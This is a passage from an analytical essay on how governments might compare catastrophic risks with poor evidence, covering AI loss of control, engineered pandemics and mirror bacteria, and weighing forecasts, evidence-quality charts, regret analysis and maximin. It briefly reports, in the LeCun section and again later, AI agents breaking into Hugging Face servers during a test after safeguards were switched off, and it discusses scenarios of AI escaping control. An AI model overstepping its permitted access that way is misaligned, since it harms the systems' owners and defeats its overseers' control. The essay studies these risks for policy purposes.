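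Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to build resilience instead, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against biological attack, for example, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biology and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Both would help whether or not the attackers used AI, so an official could fund them without deciding how much AI adds to the danger. The approach is less useful when two dangers need different defences. Screening orders would do very little about an AI system that people could not shut down, and an official who has to choose which danger to defend against still needs some view of which matters more.

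The principle about freedom is also less relevant to a budget than to a ban, because a grant to study the dangers of mirror bacteria doesn't restrict anyone. Narayanan seems comfortable with this kind of spending. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were researching them.

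### Engineered pandemics under the same test

The means of biological harm exist and people have used them, but David Thorstad's criticism of Ord makes it harder for an official to conclude that she should therefore simply fund biological defence. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Ord's arguments in *The Precipice* for a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Ord describes laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of biotechnology to more people. Thorstad accepts most of these facts, but says that sceptical experts know them too and that none of them shows how a pandemic would go from killing many people to permanently ending humanity's prospects.

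Thorstad also mentions a thousand-page report on risky pathogen research that the US government commissioned in 2014. The largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, which is far short of an existential catastrophe and about a tenth of the forecasting tournament's threshold of 800 million. But it is 800 times the threshold of 100,000 deaths in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study. Thorstad's criticism therefore removes the evidential advantage of biological weapons for the largest catastrophes, but not for smaller ones.

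Even a large set of past attacks doesn't solve this problem. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* extends the trend in death tolls from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist incidents over 50 years to human extinction. This gives a probability of three in a billion over the next 50 years, which the blog post advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

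A commenter under Thorstad's post objected that nobody can yet have empirical evidence about amateur biology in 2085, however dangerous it turns out to be. That is a fair reply to a demand for past cases, but Thorstad asks mainly for a detailed argument, which Ord could give now.

Thorstad also has his own starting point. He says that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and that a terrorist attack causing human extinction is "astronomically unlikely on priors", meaning before anyone looks at the particular evidence. He says risk probabilities can be as low as $10^{-50}$. Whether an estimate of 1 in 30 seems extraordinary depends on the starting point, and it would not surprise someone who started at 1 in 100. Thorstad gives many reasons for doubting high estimates, but he also needs a reason for starting so low.

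### Waiting for a design

Some sceptics think the discussion is premature. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Yann LeCun, then a senior researcher at Meta, replied that someone first needed at least "a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He had earlier compared such worries to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, as Madhyamam's *AI not a threat to humanity, fears preposterously ridiculous* reports.

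LeCun has a point, since many safety measures depend on details that only a design can supply. But the turbojet is an awkward example for him. The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on one in January 1930, seven years before he first ran an engine, so people could already have asked what would happen if a turbine blade broke. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces slides from a talk at MIT about LeCun's proposed design for advanced AI, which nobody has built but which he says will be safe and steerable. If a proposal on paper is enough to support that claim, it is also enough to support a claim that some other design would be dangerous.

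LeCun's test also gives different results for the two main unbuilt technologies in this comparison. It would allow an assessment of mirror bacteria now, although nobody has made such a bacterium, because people can describe one quite precisely and biologists can reason about how it would behave. Nobody has an equally agreed description of an AI beyond human control.

In another exchange, LeCun said that without a credible design people were "discussing the sex of angels", and that at worst they would fail to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* replied that this amounts to saying the risk is zero. That is a strong claim about something he says nobody can yet discuss sensibly. His argument also assumes that a system can do harm only after someone decides to deploy it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's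 servers during a test, before anyone had decided to deploy them for that use.

People can examine that incident, but they disagree about what it means. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* attributes it to tactics that the models learned in training, a badly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. The article sees a risk from powerful tools, but little evidence of machines acting of their own volition. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). These judgements are about existing systems, and people can check them again with later ones.

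Axios reports that LeCun calls any probability of AI doom a wild guess but still ranks the dangers, saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These claims are consistent, since someone can be sure that one man is taller than another without knowing either height. But LeCun needs to give reasons for his ranking, just as Ord needs to give reasons for his numbers. The same applies to *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a Brookings commentary that accepts that advanced AI could pose extreme risks and recommends dealing with more urgent harms first.

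### Hickman's defence of forecasts

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor soon after their 2024 essay. She pointed out that they make forecasts too. They refer to policies that help if the risk is "negligible", a word as vague as the "grave risk" Ord complained about. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asked by how much.

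She then argued that their standard would exclude risks that governments obviously have to think about. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, and there have been several close calls since. The nuclear policy expert James Acton compared forecasting their use today to forecasting a modern American election from the results before 1804. He still thought it worth trying, because people have to work out what would make escalation more likely. Nuclear war is an existing risk, so a rule that excludes AI because it lacks a good reference class may exclude nuclear war too.

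Hickman's example of a useful forecast was the one on Metaculus about Russia invading Ukraine. In December 2021, forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate was 45% on January 28, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and it jumped to 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Readers got a clearer view from the forecasts than from the conflicting headlines. But the question covered only about a year, and troops were visibly gathering at the border. Nobody has anything as informative about extinction from AI.

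Hickman's argument about conditional forecasts is more useful here. She imagined a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk alone comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman seems not to have noticed the error, but it helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said that the risk was negligible.

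She thinks governments benefit mainly from finding such precursors, and that the exact probability of doom matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a fairly similar view, since they support forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check within a few years. The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* also recommends agreeing on precursors, and treats the probability of AI catastrophe as different in kind from that of a bridge failing.

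The remaining disagreement is over whether evidence changes the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is very little evidence that could. The blogger Robins (2026) reported in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that his estimate had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. His revision shows that people do change these estimates, but it doesn't show that the new one is more accurate, and the two decimal places are hard to defend either way.

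### Who has to prove what

The lack of a reliable estimate doesn't justify ignoring a risk. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways", since people who cannot say how large the risk is also cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader supported policies that help if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if it is high as well. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that governments should act, so the objection applies only to their confidence about which actions to reject.

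They defend that confidence by placing the burden of proof on people who call for restrictions. Their essay gives several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. For example, people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The essay leaves out the reasons for underestimation, which they say they find less persuasive, because the people calling for restrictions are the ones relying on high estimates. This makes sense for deciding whether a government may restrict someone, but it is a bad way to find out which of two risks is bigger, because correcting only for overestimation will push the estimate down.

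Others would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a technology is safe before building it. They can also appeal to freedom, since a company that builds something dangerous exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* objects that this is circular if developers can show that a superintelligent AI is safe only by building one. But a burden on those who warn of a risk can be just as impossible to meet, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late". A government that wants a burden of proof that either side could meet has to say in advance what evidence would count, such as a particular test result or kind of accident.

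A burden of proof is less useful to an official dividing a fixed budget. If she refuses to fund work on the risk from mirror bacteria until someone proves the danger, she will spend the money on something else, perhaps on preventing an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, which is also an unproven danger.

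## The view that risks should be compared by consequences and evidence instead of probability

Officials who distrust probabilities can still compare risks by what harm each could do, how it would come about, and how well it is understood. Willis and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, took this approach in their 2024 assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. They compared AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The assessment has no separate entry for mirror bacteria, but it does compare one unbuilt technology, AI beyond human control, with one existing risk, a deliberately started pandemic.

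### Two reasons for leaving out probabilities

Willis and colleagues do give figures where they trust them. They estimate that a supervolcanic eruption occurs about once every 15,000 years and that an asteroid about three kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once every ten million years. Over the 30 years that the Act specifies, those rates come to probabilities of about 0.2% and 0.0003%, so an official can easily tell which event is more likely. For nuclear war this century, they found published estimates ranging from negligible to more than 80% and did not choose between them.

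Willis and colleagues' first reason for not relying on probabilities is that there is too little evidence to estimate them well. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and scientists understand the processes behind extreme climate change poorly. Some analysts would fill such gaps with structured surveys of experts, but Willis and colleagues thought these would probably be inadequate for very new risks. They expected to have low confidence in any probability estimate for such a risk for the foreseeable future.

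This problem also affects existing risks. Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was good enough to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe for only two of the six dangers, space impacts and supervolcanoes. The other four included AI, nuclear war and pandemics, although nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and people have used biological ones. Usable probabilities are therefore roughly limited to natural risks, and a risk that depends on human choice can easily lack one even if it already exists.

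They describe many of these dangers as deeply uncertain, meaning that any probability estimate would be very imprecise and that people poorly understand the effects of possible actions. Their chapter on AI quotes a fuller definition from earlier work on long-term planning. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, which model describes the situation, which probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. These problems do not arise when an insurer estimates how many cars will crash next year.

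In the assessment, Willis and colleagues call uncertainty "aleatory" if research could reduce it and "epistemic" if the answer is unknowable, which is roughly the reverse of how risk analysts ordinarily use the terms.

Willis and colleagues' second reason is that the six dangers arise in very different ways. Eruptions and impacts come from natural processes much older than humanity. People have lived with epidemics and the threat of nuclear war for a long time, though both are changing. AI is new. They feared that comparing these dangers mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

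The second reason is weaker than the first. People use a common scale because the things they are comparing differ, as when they weigh a whale and a lorry in tonnes. A probability on its own does not show how it was reached, so a 1% based on geological records looks the same as a 1% that somebody guessed. But an analyst can solve that by printing a grade for the evidence next to each probability.

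### The same questions about every danger

In place of a probability, Willis and colleagues ask the same questions about each danger. They want to know how it could lead to catastrophe, what the consequences would be, what remains uncertain, how the risk will change over the next decade, and what people could do about it. They sort the consequences into four kinds:

- deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude, from millions or fewer up to billions
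- damage to ecosystems
- disruption of economies and governments
- reduced human capability, which covers losses such as poor health and having less control over one's surroundings

The last three also have scales for how severe, how widespread and how long-lasting the harm would be.

Counting only deaths would miss some outcomes that people fear from AI. If AI systems permanently took over most important decisions, few people might die, but many would call the result a catastrophe. Willis and colleagues can record this as a loss of human capability. They admit that this is the hardest of their four kinds of consequence to define, and they do not try to measure it precisely.

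They also wanted a comparison that people with different moral views could accept. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live will care most about extinction, even if it is very unlikely. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this creates a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Anyone who calculates a single figure for expected loss has to take a side in this dispute by deciding whether to count future people among the losses. Listing the consequences separately leaves that choice to the reader.

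In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this approach keeps the scenario $s_i$ and the damage $x_i$ but replaces the probability with a judgement $e_i$ about the quality of the evidence:

$$\{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\} \;\rightarrow\; \{(s_i, e_i, x_i)\}$$

The quality of the evidence about a risk is different from the risk's probability. Good evidence can show that a risk is tiny, as it does for large asteroids, and a risk with poor evidence may be large. Willis and colleagues make a related point in a footnote, warning that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability".

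Their questions do show a useful difference between a deliberate pandemic and an AI beyond human control. They could describe most of the steps leading to the pandemic. They judged that the necessary knowledge and equipment were spreading and that intent was perhaps the most important remaining limit. They also expected researchers to overcome, within about 30 years, many of the scientific obstacles to engineering such a pathogen. But they could not say which actions by a highly capable AI would cause a global catastrophe. For a research funder, this suggests that work on pandemics might look at what deters people from attacking, while work on AI would have to start by describing how the catastrophe would unfold.

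However, Willis and colleagues still judge likelihood. They call the chance of AI escaping human control within a century unknowable, but write that there is "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. Many readers will take that to mean it probably won't. One of their tables also lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, although they write that the uncertainty is too great to determine the change with any confidence. These judgements are harder to check than a stated probability, because it isn't clear what would show them to be wrong.

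### A chart of reach and evidence

Willis and colleagues then place the dangers on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how far the harm would spread, from regional to global. The vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, with the weakest at the top. Their last chapter gives advice for different parts of the chart, and the table below arranges that advice by quadrant.

| | Mostly regional harm | Global harm |
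|---|---|---|
| **Weaker evidence** | No examples named in the advice. The general advice for weak evidence applies: scenario planning, games and exercises | AI, deliberate pandemics and extreme climate change. Scenario planning and exercises, along with international dialogue and monitoring |
| **Stronger evidence** | Small asteroids, local effects of eruptions, and natural hazards made worse by climate change. Write and test plans within existing emergency systems | Natural pandemics, larger asteroids and the global effects of huge eruptions. Make plans with other countries |

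AI and deliberate pandemics fall in the same quadrant of the chart, with much the same advice for each, so the chart does not rank one above the other. An official could not use it to argue that biological weapons should come first because they already exist, or that AI should come first.

The chart leaves out a lot that a ranking would need. Geographic extent is a poor guide to how many people would die, since COVID-19 and a far deadlier pandemic would both count as global. Countries had reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths by September 2023. Willis and colleagues calculate, for the sake of argument, that a pandemic as deadly as the early years of the sixth-century plague of Justinian would kill 2 to 2.5 billion people in a population of ten billion.

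The chart also leaves out likelihood. It puts natural pandemics in the same quadrant as larger asteroids, although pandemics are far more common than large impacts. The advice to plan with other countries may be right for both, but nobody would want to spend the same amount on each. The chart is therefore more useful for deciding what kind of work a government should do on a danger than for deciding how much it should spend.

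### Choosing an action without knowing the odds

Willis and colleagues recommend choosing actions that work reasonably well across many possible futures, instead of the best action for the most likely future. They suggest testing a set of measures against a wide range of scenarios, finding out where the set fails, and changing it as people learn more. Where possible, the set should include measures that help against several dangers.

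One way to do this is to compare regrets. The regret of a choice in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. Suppose an official can fund defence against biological attack, prevention of a disaster from an unbuilt technology, or general resilience such as food stocks and spare hospital capacity. The table gives invented death tolls, in millions, for each choice.

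| Choice | If the attack happens | If the unbuilt technology causes a disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defence | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Prevention of the other disaster | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| General resilience | 35 | 60 | 20 |

If the unbuilt technology causes a disaster, 100 million people die under biological defence, compared with 40 million under prevention, so the regret from choosing biological defence is 60 million deaths. General resilience is not the best choice in any scenario, but its maximum regret is the lowest of all the options. The official can work this out without estimating any probabilities.

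She can also work backwards to find which probabilities would change her decision. If exactly one of the two disasters will happen, resilience gives the lowest expected deaths when the chance that the unbuilt technology causes it is between about 27% and 56%. Below that range she should fund biological defence, and above it she should fund prevention. She therefore only has to judge which of the three ranges the probability falls in, without estimating it precisely. This helps when experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, although estimates that far apart may well fall in all three ranges.

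The method can favor a choice that increases expected deaths. If the official is confident that the chance is only 5%, choosing resilience would raise expected deaths from 24 million to about 36 million. Because the method ignores probabilities, it also gives a great deal of influence to whoever imagines the worst scenario. If the unbuilt technology's disaster were ten times as deadly under every choice, prevention would have the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely that disaster was.

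### How weak evidence can turn into a smaller budget

Willis and colleagues recommend developing plans and strategies for a danger when "adequate evidence" supports its assessment. Taken on its own, this standard would put unbuilt technologies at a disadvantage, because there is nearly always less evidence about a technology that nobody has made to work than about one that people have used.

They don't discount these dangers in principle or want governments to ignore them. They write that deeply uncertain processes can matter a lot for policy, and compare planners who leave them out to someone who looks for lost keys only under the lamppost because the light is better there. They call for federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty, and for planning methods designed for dangers that will stay uncertain.

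In practice they might still get less money. A plan for natural pandemics can lead to vaccine factories and stocks of medicine, while a scenario exercise usually leads to a report. This affects deliberate pandemics less, because many of the same vaccines, hospitals and tracking systems would help against a natural disease. An AI beyond human control has no well-documented natural counterpart that the same defences would work against. Requiring adequate evidence therefore mostly disadvantages the unbuilt technology, even though both dangers are in the same quadrant of the chart.

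Their table of countermeasures has a similar problem. For AI, the row for reducing the severity of harm is empty and the row for response and recovery reads "not applicable". They were less strict about supervolcanoes, for which they list untested ideas such as catching the erupted material with "stratospheric tents or sky bots". They can at least describe the damage from an eruption, which gives planners something to work with. But they also say that AI could make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, and food stocks would feed the survivors of a nuclear war whether or not AI had helped to start it. Elsewhere they say that stronger societies, capable governments and civil defence would help against many, and possibly all, of the dangers, so "general measures only" would have been a more accurate entry for AI.

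If nobody can plan for recovery, prevention becomes more valuable. Willis and colleagues list several ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, keeping the ability to undo changes to a system, and pausing development until safety protocols exist. A government could take "not applicable" as a reason to move money from recovery to prevention, but it would be a mistake to take it as a reason to spend less on AI risk.

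A comparison based on the quality of evidence also goes out of date when the evidence changes. In 2024, Willis and colleagues described scenarios of AI escaping control as thought exercises without an empirical basis. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has since provided some evidence about the early steps of such a scenario. An assessment that the law requires only every ten years could miss a lot of such evidence.

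### Acute and chronic risks in Britain

The British government updates its public list of risks much more often, and it does score them by likelihood. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, was published in July, and the previous edition dates from 2025. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the underlying assessment as a continuing process, updated so that planners can work from recent data.

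The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) places each acute risk, meaning a distinct emergency, on a matrix according to officials' judgments of its likelihood and impact. The new edition rates a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the most severe risks, with a high likelihood and a potentially catastrophic impact, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions to business.

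These scores suit a hospital or a county council preparing for the next few years, but they cannot rank dangers that would kill a tenth of humanity. In the 2023 edition, officials estimated the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years and of other events over five, so they could not score a technology that somebody might build in ten years. The top band for deaths began at just over 1,000, so a biological attack that killed 2,000 people in Britain would get the same score for deaths as one that killed two million.

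The UK government covers slower dangers in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which describes 26 medium- to long-term risks in seven themes, including technology and biosecurity. The 2023 register listed biological attacks under terrorism, together with chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, while the government treats the expansion of engineering biology (the design of living things for practical uses) as a chronic risk.

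The 2025 register also mentions AI as a chronic risk. In February 2026 someone in Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis pointed to the existing mention and said that officials kept all the risks under review (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A loss of control does not fit that category well. Dependence on AI grows slowly, but AI systems could escape control in a few days, and emergency planners would have to deal with that as an acute event. Sorting risks by speed leaves no obvious place for a sudden event that may be many years away.

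The new edition does include some technological emergencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists new scenarios such as cyber-attacks on water infrastructure and a mass computer outage like the one a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024. A convincing scenario is easier to write after a similar emergency has occurred, which again puts unbuilt technologies at a disadvantage.

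### Ranking by panels of ordinary people

Neither the American chart nor the British matrix specifies how to weigh different harms against each other. In deliberative ranking, a panel, usually of laypeople, does this weighing. Researchers first write a short summary of each danger, covering the same attributes in the same order. The panel members rank the dangers individually, discuss their reasons as a group, and then rank them again. This produces an order of priority and a record of why people disagreed.

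The comparison depends heavily on which attributes are chosen. For health and safety risks, Willis and colleagues list deaths and injuries, how long the harm takes to appear, how well scientists understand it, how uncertain the risk is, and how far people can control their exposure. For homeland security risks, they draw on *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, by Willis, Tighe and colleagues, and other work to add harms such as economic damage and disruption of government.

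Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a government cannot justify restricting people on the basis of a number that those people have no reason to accept. A panel's ranking has an advantage over a table of expert estimates on this point because it comes with the reasons its members gave each other, and people outside the panel can read the same summaries and argue with them.

Panels can make predictable mistakes, though. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that as a death toll rises, each further increase affects people less, so a panel may treat a billion deaths as only slightly worse than a hundred million. People also tend to judge a risk as larger if they dread it, and they dread things that seem uncontrollable and that nobody chose to be exposed to. Both an AI beyond human control and biological weapons fit that description. The terrorism scholar Jessica Stern called biological agents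 mysterious, indiscriminate and invisible, among other things, all of which she said are features of dreaded risks. Dread may therefore move both dangers up a panel's list without helping much to decide which should come first.

The homeland security attributes also include how often an event occurs. Researchers can find this in records for floods, but no event involving mirror bacteria has ever occurred. Reporting that fact gives the panel almost no information about the future, and adding an expert's estimate reintroduces the probability that the method was supposed to avoid. If researchers leave the frequency blank, each panel member will have to guess, and two members may rank mirror bacteria differently because one assumes a chance of 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000. Discussion will help only if somebody asks them what they assumed.

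## The view that irreversible harm should decide, whatever its probability

On one view, people should refuse to take any step that could do enormous, irreversible harm, however unlikely the harm is. A panel that takes this view doesn't need to know how often mirror bacteria would cause disasters, which nobody can tell it. In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed a rule of this kind in *Science*. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

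Some of these scientists had hoped to make the bacteria themselves. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting in Virginia in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for ambitious projects that the US National Science Foundation could fund. They settled on mirror bacteria, which might produce new kinds of drugs. Kate Adamala, the first author of the warning, shared a grant to explore the technology. By 2024 she and many others involved in the meeting had changed their minds.

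### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Known life mostly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. These molecules work by fitting together, and a reversed molecule often won't fit, just as a left glove won't fit a right hand. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

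Adamala and colleagues fear that the defences that kill ordinary bacteria would not work against mirror bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually clears them. It detects them mainly with receptors that bind to molecules of a particular handedness. Much of its later response depends on cutting up their proteins, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut. Undetected mirror bacteria might multiply until they killed the host, even without any special ability to cause disease.

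Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might not be able to consume them. Mirror bacteria would still need food, but many bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. New drugs and resistant crops would give only partial protection, because nobody could deploy them across the world's ecosystems.

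### A rule that gives no probability

The 2024 article estimates that the ability to make mirror life is "likely at least a decade away". Two of its authors later wrote in Think Global Health that it could take 10 to 30 years. The article gives no probability that someone will make a mirror bacterium or that one would cause a catastrophe. Its rule is that the organisms should not be made unless there is evidence that they are safe, and an official can follow that rule without knowing either probability.

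Adamala and colleagues want funders not to support research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and governments not to permit it. They would also stop anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They recommend no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, which might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

The rule still depends on a rough judgement of likelihood, since the group that proposed it would not have done so for a danger it thought fanciful. Ornes reports that in late 2023 and early 2024 the group asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence, and was not satisfied that anyone had. The 299-page technical report published alongside the article sets out the reasoning. Asking experts to refute a claim is a sensible way to find mistakes, but when the claim is about an organism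 nobody has made, they can fail because they lack the evidence. Their failure does little to show whether the probability is 1% or 50%.

It is also unclear what evidence of safety would be compelling. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that British experts who met in January 2025 concluded that people would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed. If that applied to every important risk, nobody could get such evidence without first creating mirror life. But researchers can learn something from mirror components alone. Attendees at a September 2025 workshop, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), suggested testing the immune response to these components in animals or in lab-grown miniature organs.

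At the same workshop, the bioethicist Alta Charo drew a warning from the debate over genome editing. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit advised scientists not to make heritable changes to human genomes until there was a "societal consensus", but did not define the term. Charo said that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. Her criticism also applies to the *Science* article, which doesn't specify which experimental results would be enough.

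### Perrin's objections and the replies

The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the article gave readers an inflated view of the danger but found the technical report more reasonable. He wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and the many drugs doctors already have.

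Some immune defences work regardless of handedness. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* (2025) describes one, the alternative complement pathway, which is always active and attacks any cell that cannot switch it off. Ordinary microbes evade it with molecules that fit the host's own, but a mirror bacterium's reversed versions would not fit, so it might be easier to kill. AAI notes that the scientists who issued the warning also think this pathway might respond. *Microbial Primer* (2026) accepts that such defences could keep some activity, but says it is unclear how the body would increase their production if it had not detected an infection.

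Reversed chemistry could also make infection harder. The British experts noted that a mirror bacterium might be unable to invade its host's cells, and that nobody knows how far this would offset its ability to evade the immune system. This is a good point about bacteria that have to live inside cells, but a much weaker one about bacteria that could grow in blood or tissue, which are the ones Adamala and colleagues describe.

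The British experts agreed with Perrin that some current antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that few would, because most antibiotics have to fit a target of the usual handedness. Hospitals might therefore treat some patients, but no one could give antibiotics to every forest and field.

The most important objection to the idea that mirror bacteria could cause a global catastrophe is that they might not spread at all. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling in which natural cells outcompete them in the wild. If that is right, an escape might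 harm some people without damaging the biosphere. The result depends on assumptions about food and predators that nobody can check against a real mirror bacterium, because none exists.

By 2026 the scientists still disagreed. According to the National Academies' proceedings, which record individual views and not a consensus, attendees raised the point that "significant evidence to inform threat assessments is lacking." The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told them that the risks and benefits of mirror biology are difficult, if not impossible, to quantify. International bodies have mostly sided with the warning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, says that mirror life could in some scenarios be catastrophic for humanity, and calls for governments to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make it. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

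### How early to stop

Few doubters want anyone to make mirror bacteria now. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, is one of the main critics of the proposed restrictions. He objects to restricting basic research this far ahead, but writes in *Nature* that it should be uncontroversial to prohibit the creation of anything, mirror-image or natural, that could endanger health or the environment (Zhu, 2025).

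Zhu describes the danger as distant. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest yet reported, and has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine cells use to build proteins. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Zhu proposes treating the first ordinary cell built this way as a checkpoint, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build and governments would still have time to act.

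Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, arguing that the possibility of irreversible harm is reason enough to plan now. They argue that adjusting the rules as the science develops would provide little protection, because there are few reliable early warning signs and the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. They work with RAND, which also produced the 2024 government assessment.

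The disagreement is about how long it would take to get from an ordinary synthetic cell to a mirror one. Zhu thinks it would take a long time. Adamala and colleagues think that once a method for building ordinary cells exists, and chemists can make the mirror parts, someone could build a mirror cell in the same way. They also describe a way to convert an ordinary cell step by step, which might bypass the checkpoint, though Zhu sees too little evidence that it would work. If the gap were five years and a treaty took ten, the checkpoint would come too late. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) reports that governments had not yet set out any policy on the subject.

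### Maximin

Decision theorists have a general version of the scientists' rule, called maximin. For each option, a person looks only at its worst possible outcome, and then chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If $u(a,s)$ is how good the result of option $a$ is when the world turns out to be in state $s$, maximin picks the option that achieves

$$\max_a \min_s u(a,s)$$

No probability appears in the formula. Here is how it applies to a laboratory that could make a mirror bacterium:

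| Choice | If mirror bacteria are dangerous | If mirror bacteria are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Make them | Possibly mass deaths and permanent damage to ecosystems | A new way to manufacture mirror molecules |
| Don't make them | Chemists go on making mirror molecules by other means | Chemists go on making mirror molecules by other means |

The worst outcome in the first row is far worse than anything in the second, so the laboratory should not make them. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-wrote the warning, makes nearly the same argument. He told Ornes that the risk of losing humanity's whole future is "not worth any small fraction of the economy".

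Maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, would be a bad rule for daily life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone with a dull job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago but has to fly there to take it. Under maximin he should stay, because the plane might crash. John Rawls, the philosopher who made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it suited only unusual situations, in which people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and could find the alternatives intolerable if they turned out badly. Mirror bacteria meet all three conditions fairly well, while the job offer fails at least the first two.

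Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, defended a similarly limited version for governments. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a general precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulations also create risks, and the principle would therefore forbid the regulations too. But in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he accepted that when regulators cannot estimate a catastrophe's probability, they may sensibly choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule called maximin. He said they should first consider what they would lose by doing so, and how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's.

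Sunstein compares precaution against irreversible harm to buying an option, because a government gives something up now to keep a choice open until it knows more. This fits mirror bacteria well, since scientists who wait can still make them later, but an accidental release could not be undone. Irreversibility alone is too common to decide anything, though. A patient who dies because a ban delayed a drug has also suffered irreversible harm, so the size of the harm has to matter too.

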